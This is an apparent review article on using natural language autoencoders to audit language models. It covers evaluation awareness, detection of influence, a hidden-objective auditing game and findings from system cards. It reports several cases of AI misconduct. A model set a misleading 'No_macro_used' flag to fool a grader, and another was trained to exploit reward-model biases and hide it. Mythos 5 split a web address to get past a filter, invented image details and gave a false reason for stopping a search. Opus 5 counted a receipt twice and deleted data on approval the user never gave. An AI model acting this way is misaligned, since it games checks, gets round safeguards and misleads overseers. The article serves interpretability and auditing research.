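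The methods also got different questions right, although training on the same task increased the overlap between oracles and self-reports. Each method works from different input, so this difference doesn't mean that one of them must be wrong. According to Bai, they may describe different parts of the same computation, or some of the descriptions may have little basis in it. Either way, researchers can't check one method by assuming that another is correct.

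### An oracle that described its own prompt

Bai's group also applied the methods to 600 prompts from three safety and capability tests, to see which would indicate that Qwen 2.5 7B recognised that it was being evaluated. Self-reports indicated this most often, while the oracle and the NLA did so less than 5% of the time.

Self-reports may not have been more accurate, though. Every prompt came from a test, so a model that always answered yes would have had a perfect score. Testing ordinary conversations too would have provided a false-positive rate. The question put to the model also mentioned evaluation, which the NLA's prompt does not. In comparisons on two other models, the oracle indicated more awareness than self-reports did on Qwen3 8B and less on Gemma 2 9B.

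One of the oracle's explanations shows how a correct answer can be based on the wrong evidence. The oracle leaned towards calling the interaction an evaluation because of its "structured format and specific layer mention". But the layer was mentioned in the oracle's own prompt, just before its row of placeholders, and not in the target model's input. The oracle had apparently treated features of its own prompt as evidence about the target.

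The group saw this error in an oracle they had trained on a narrow set of tasks, but not in the released oracles, which had more varied training. Activations from an ordinary conversation would be a good control, because the layer number and placeholders would stay the same.

### An influence and its effect

Auditors often want to know why a model gave an answer, which is harder to establish than what it was about to say. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence* (2026), Sood tested whether descriptions reveal that someone has swayed a model. The experiments used one released NLA for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

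Sood asked the target model each question twice, once plainly and once with an added influence. The influence could be a user's stated opinion, a claim that most people in a survey had chosen a certain option, or four earlier questions that all had the same letter as their answer. Sood counted a trial as swayed if the model switched to the answer the influence favoured. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in descriptions of the activation at the end of each influenced prompt.

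The following AUC scores are for survey questions about opinions, where 0.5 is chance:

| What the classifier had to recover | AUC from the descriptions |
|---|---|
| The answer the model gave | 0.98 or higher |
| The direction of the influence | 0.81 and 0.92, in the two cases where Sood could measure it |
| Whether the influence changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The first two facts are already in the transcript, so an auditor would need the tool only for the third. On that question, knowing the model's answer alone gave scores of 0.58 and 0.62, so the descriptions added nothing beyond that answer.

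A linear probe on the same activations did better than the descriptions. With the claimed survey result, the probe scored 0.859 and the descriptions scored 0.577. A probe restricted to a single dimension still scored 0.765. With a stated opinion, the full probe led by only 0.683 to 0.601, and the single-dimension probe was no better than chance. Sood points out that the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained to answer exactly this question.

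The probe may have succeeded by detecting that the model was unsure about a question and therefore easy to influence. The activation need not have recorded a change of mind, because a trial counts as swayed only by comparison with a separate run, and that run had no effect on the activation. The model's uncertainty would still be useful information that the descriptions left out.

On an older set of questions, the descriptions did much better on the third task, with scores of 0.83 to 0.92. That set contains only 32 distinct claims, and a stated opinion swayed both models in 47% of trials. Sood considers it an easier test because the trials share so much wording.

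To find out why the information was missing, Sood added a sentence to each description saying that the user's opinion had swayed the model, or that it had not. If the reconstructor could use this information, the true sentence should have improved the rebuilt activation more than the false one. Their effects did not differ significantly, and both made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence did. Sood suggests that training never rewarded the verbaliser for reporting the connection. This is plausible, since reconstructors don't use most specific claims. But the reconstructor's training data may also have included few sentences of this kind, in which case it might be unable to use them even if the information would help.

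### Checking the grading model

Sood had also planned to have a language model read the descriptions, as many studies do, but tested the model first. It received pairs of descriptions from runs where the target had given the same answer, and had to pick the one from the swayed run. It did well when Sood added a sentence that named the influence, and much worse without it.

Sood then planted an unusual word in every description from a swayed run and in none of the others. The grading model picked the right description in 43.0% of pairs for the Qwen NLA and 70.5% for the Gemma NLA, compared with 50% for guessing. This test may be somewhat unfair, because a grading model that detected the word would still have to infer that it marked a swayed run. Sood also acknowledges that the setup may partly explain the results.

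The result gives good reason to distrust a grading model that finds nothing, and Sood used word classifiers for the main experiments instead. Bai used a language model to extract and check the predictions behind the 60.8% figure, so that figure could also contain such errors. A researcher can estimate them by grading a sample by hand and by planting a few clear statements to see how many the grading model misses.

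### Two strange answers from Claude

When auditing a model before release, researchers often start from a strange transcript and use the descriptions to look for an explanation. They did this with the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in other languages. In the Russian example, the user's message mentioned vodka, but that word doesn't seem to have been the cue. The descriptions mentioned Russian before it appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

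The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them.

The champagne test showed that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to answer in Russian, and the search showed that the faulty data existed. Neither result directly confirms that the model had formed a belief about the user's native language. To prove that the data caused the behaviour, someone would have to retrain the model without it. But the descriptions did lead the researchers to look for a specific fault, which they found.

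In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions at the token where the model gave its answer also referred to deception.

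The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool. This feature had more influence on the final answer than the feature for numbers ending in 92, which was active on the tool's result. The graph therefore supports the first part of the explanation, that the model relied on its own earlier answer.

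It doesn't test the part about deception. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. This interpretation is reasonable, but descriptions omit a lot, so the lack of an earlier mention is weak evidence that there was no plan. Someone who read only the description at the answer might have reported that the model was lying.

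A third case, from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, has less independent support. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The script itself shows that this was untrue, but only the descriptions suggest that the variable was meant to mislead a grader. The experiment with odd and even numbers followed up on this kind of reasoning, but in a different model and a much simpler setting.

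### Agents investigating a misaligned model

Researchers can test an auditing method more conclusively on a model whose hidden objective they chose themselves. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes such a model and reports that three of four human teams discovered its objective, using training-data analysis, sparse autoencoders and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour.

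Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that score answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal doing so.

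Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model with different sets of tools. An agent won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic reports that when the agents had no access to the training data, those with an NLA won 12–15% of the time. Those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations from when it was writing the answer. Some described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but didn't show what connected those biases.

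The improvement is clear, but agents with an NLA still failed about six times out of seven, and several details of the setup helped them. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a relevant feature there. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, as they did for their main NLAs, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

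The scoring may also have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using criteria from an earlier study. The researchers thought these criteria gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this and adjusted the criteria until Claude's grades matched their own on 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it favours agents that use internal evidence.

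Some of the information in the descriptions may also have come from the verbaliser's own weights rather than from the activations. The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It might have drawn on that knowledge when given an activation related to chocolate, even if the activation itself didn't encode anything about reward models. This would still be a valid discovery in an audit, because the copied weights contain only what the target model had learned, but it would be weaker evidence about what the target was representing at that moment. A verbaliser made from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show which source the information came from.

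The NLA's benefit also depended on which other tools the agents had. When agents could search only the pretraining documents, they often found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA gave no advantage. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched data from the later stages of training. The NLA did help these agents. It didn't significantly increase the number of individual odd behaviours that agents found.

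### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

Researchers can't plant a known answer as easily when the question is whether a model suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it, along with a compromising secret about him. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but the descriptions included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

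The researchers couldn't observe what the model believed, so they made three changes that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

The first was the comparison with ordinary use described earlier, which flagged a transcript if at least one of its 50 descriptions was positive. A language model graded the descriptions and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a set of 186. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never expressed any suspicion. The method flagged 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions, compared with under 1% of ordinary Claude.ai conversations.

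These differences could arise partly because the text of benchmark problems looks different from that of ordinary requests. Some descriptions named the benchmark. The verbaliser could have recovered the problem's format from the activation and recognised the benchmark from that, whether or not the target model had recognised it.

For the second change, the researchers steered the model with a vector, the difference in activations between a prompt that said the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. On six evaluations, adding the vector raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share. In separate data from the Opus 4.6 audit, stronger negative steering steadily reduced both spoken and unspoken suspicion on three evaluations. On six others, the model showed almost no suspicion even before steering.

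Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, so differences in the prompt can't explain a change in the descriptions. But it alters the same activations that the verbaliser describes. If a concept appears more often in the descriptions after positive steering, that shows the NLA can detect the concept when it is present, not that the concept was there before. Negative steering is more informative, because it can only reduce mentions of a concept that the descriptions already contained. The drop in spoken suspicion also shows that the vector affected the model's behaviour and not only the NLA's output.

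The third change was to make the prompts more realistic. Rewriting them never raised the share of flagged transcripts, but it also removed clues from the text.

Together, these tests support the claim that the measure tends to rise and fall with the model's suspicion. They don't show what any particular value means, since many different scales could move in the right direction. The percentages also depend heavily on the number of tokens examined. Suppose every description has the same chance $q$ of being positive and the descriptions are independent. A rate of 26% then implies

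$$1-(1-q)^{50}=0.26 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 0.6\%$$

With the same $q$, examining ten tokens would flag about 6% of transcripts and examining 200 would flag about 70%. Real descriptions aren't independent, so these aren't estimates for SWE-bench, but they show how much the reported share of flagged transcripts can depend on an arbitrary choice of how many tokens to examine.

The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it indicated less suspicion than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. Anthropic is less careful in its summary for general readers, where it presents the 26% as the share of problems on which Claude is aware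 of being evaluated.

A behavioural test offers some independent evidence that models can recognise evaluations without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute. In one of the institute's safety evaluations, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test 9.8% of the time. When the institute showed it pairs of real and synthetic deployment data and asked which was which, the model was right 95% of the time. The model can therefore notice differences that it rarely mentions, but this doesn't show that it was thinking about them while it worked.

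### Descriptions in system cards

By June 2026, Anthropic was using NLA descriptions in a largely automated part of its pre-release audits. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, probes first flagged transcripts that might contain concerning behaviour. A Claude-based investigator then read NLA descriptions of the worst of these, and of misaligned transcripts from other sources, and looked for conflicts between the model's internal representations and its stated reasoning.

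Anthropic cautions that the descriptions are not reliable readouts of the model's thoughts. On its own, a description is evidence only that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, not that the model is reasoning about them or acting on them.

In July, Anthropic used a similar process for Opus 5, mostly on an earlier version from training. Claude grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed the results. The themes included awareness of graders, of manipulation and of destructive actions, as well as invented user consent. Several examples from the two system cards show how much the descriptions added to the transcripts:

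| Case | What the descriptions suggested | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 tries to reach a forbidden web address | It knew it was getting around a filter | It split the address into pieces after the filter had rejected it |
| Mythos 5 describes an image | It knew the details were invented | There was no image |
| Mythos 5 stops an exhaustive search after one tool call | It thought it was running out of tokens | A counter showed 2.43 million tokens left |
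| Opus 5 audits expenses | It expected a lenient grader | It counted a receipt twice and left out the note it had planned to include |
| Opus 5 deletes data despite a block | It believed the user had approved | The user had not approved |

In the first case, a reader could reach nearly the same conclusion from the split address alone. The conclusion in the second case also depends little on the descriptions, except for the claim that the model knew it was inventing details.

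In the cases about tokens and user approval, the descriptions contradict the transcript, so the verbaliser can't have copied these claims from the text. But researchers usually call a claim that contradicts the text a confabulation. Anthropic attributed the error to the verbaliser when a description of the rabbit couplet mentioned a white jacket, but suggested that the error was the model's when a description mentioned approval the user had never given. The descriptions alone aren't enough to tell whether the verbaliser or the model made the error.

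Researchers could help test Anthropic's interpretation by adding a clear statement that the user has not approved the deletion, then checking whether the descriptions stop mentioning approval and whether the model stops deleting the data. They could also count how often descriptions mention approval before harmless actions. Invented consent appeared as a theme, which is some support for the interpretation, but the investigator was looking for this kind of conflict in transcripts that other tools had already flagged. Its frequency in those transcripts is therefore little evidence of how often it happens in general.

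Most of the automated steps also relied on Claude models, including the verbaliser, the investigator and the grouping of results. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, but those who reviewed the Opus 5 findings started from material that Claude had selected and summarised.

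Anthropic qualifies its interpretation of some cases. In one simulated conversation, Mythos 5 calmly refused to consent to retraining and said it wouldn't resist, while the descriptions referred to sabotage. Anthropic notes that the conversation's subject could have prompted them, and that the model showed no serious resistance in its behaviour. In another case, Mythos 5 refused a harmful request, and the descriptions suggested that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says it can't tell whether this suspicion contributed to the refusal.

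Other passages make stronger claims. The heading for the web address case describes the model as "knowingly bypassing" the rule. The card's summary says Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive. Both statements attribute knowledge to the model, but Anthropic itself cautions that a description alone can show only an association.
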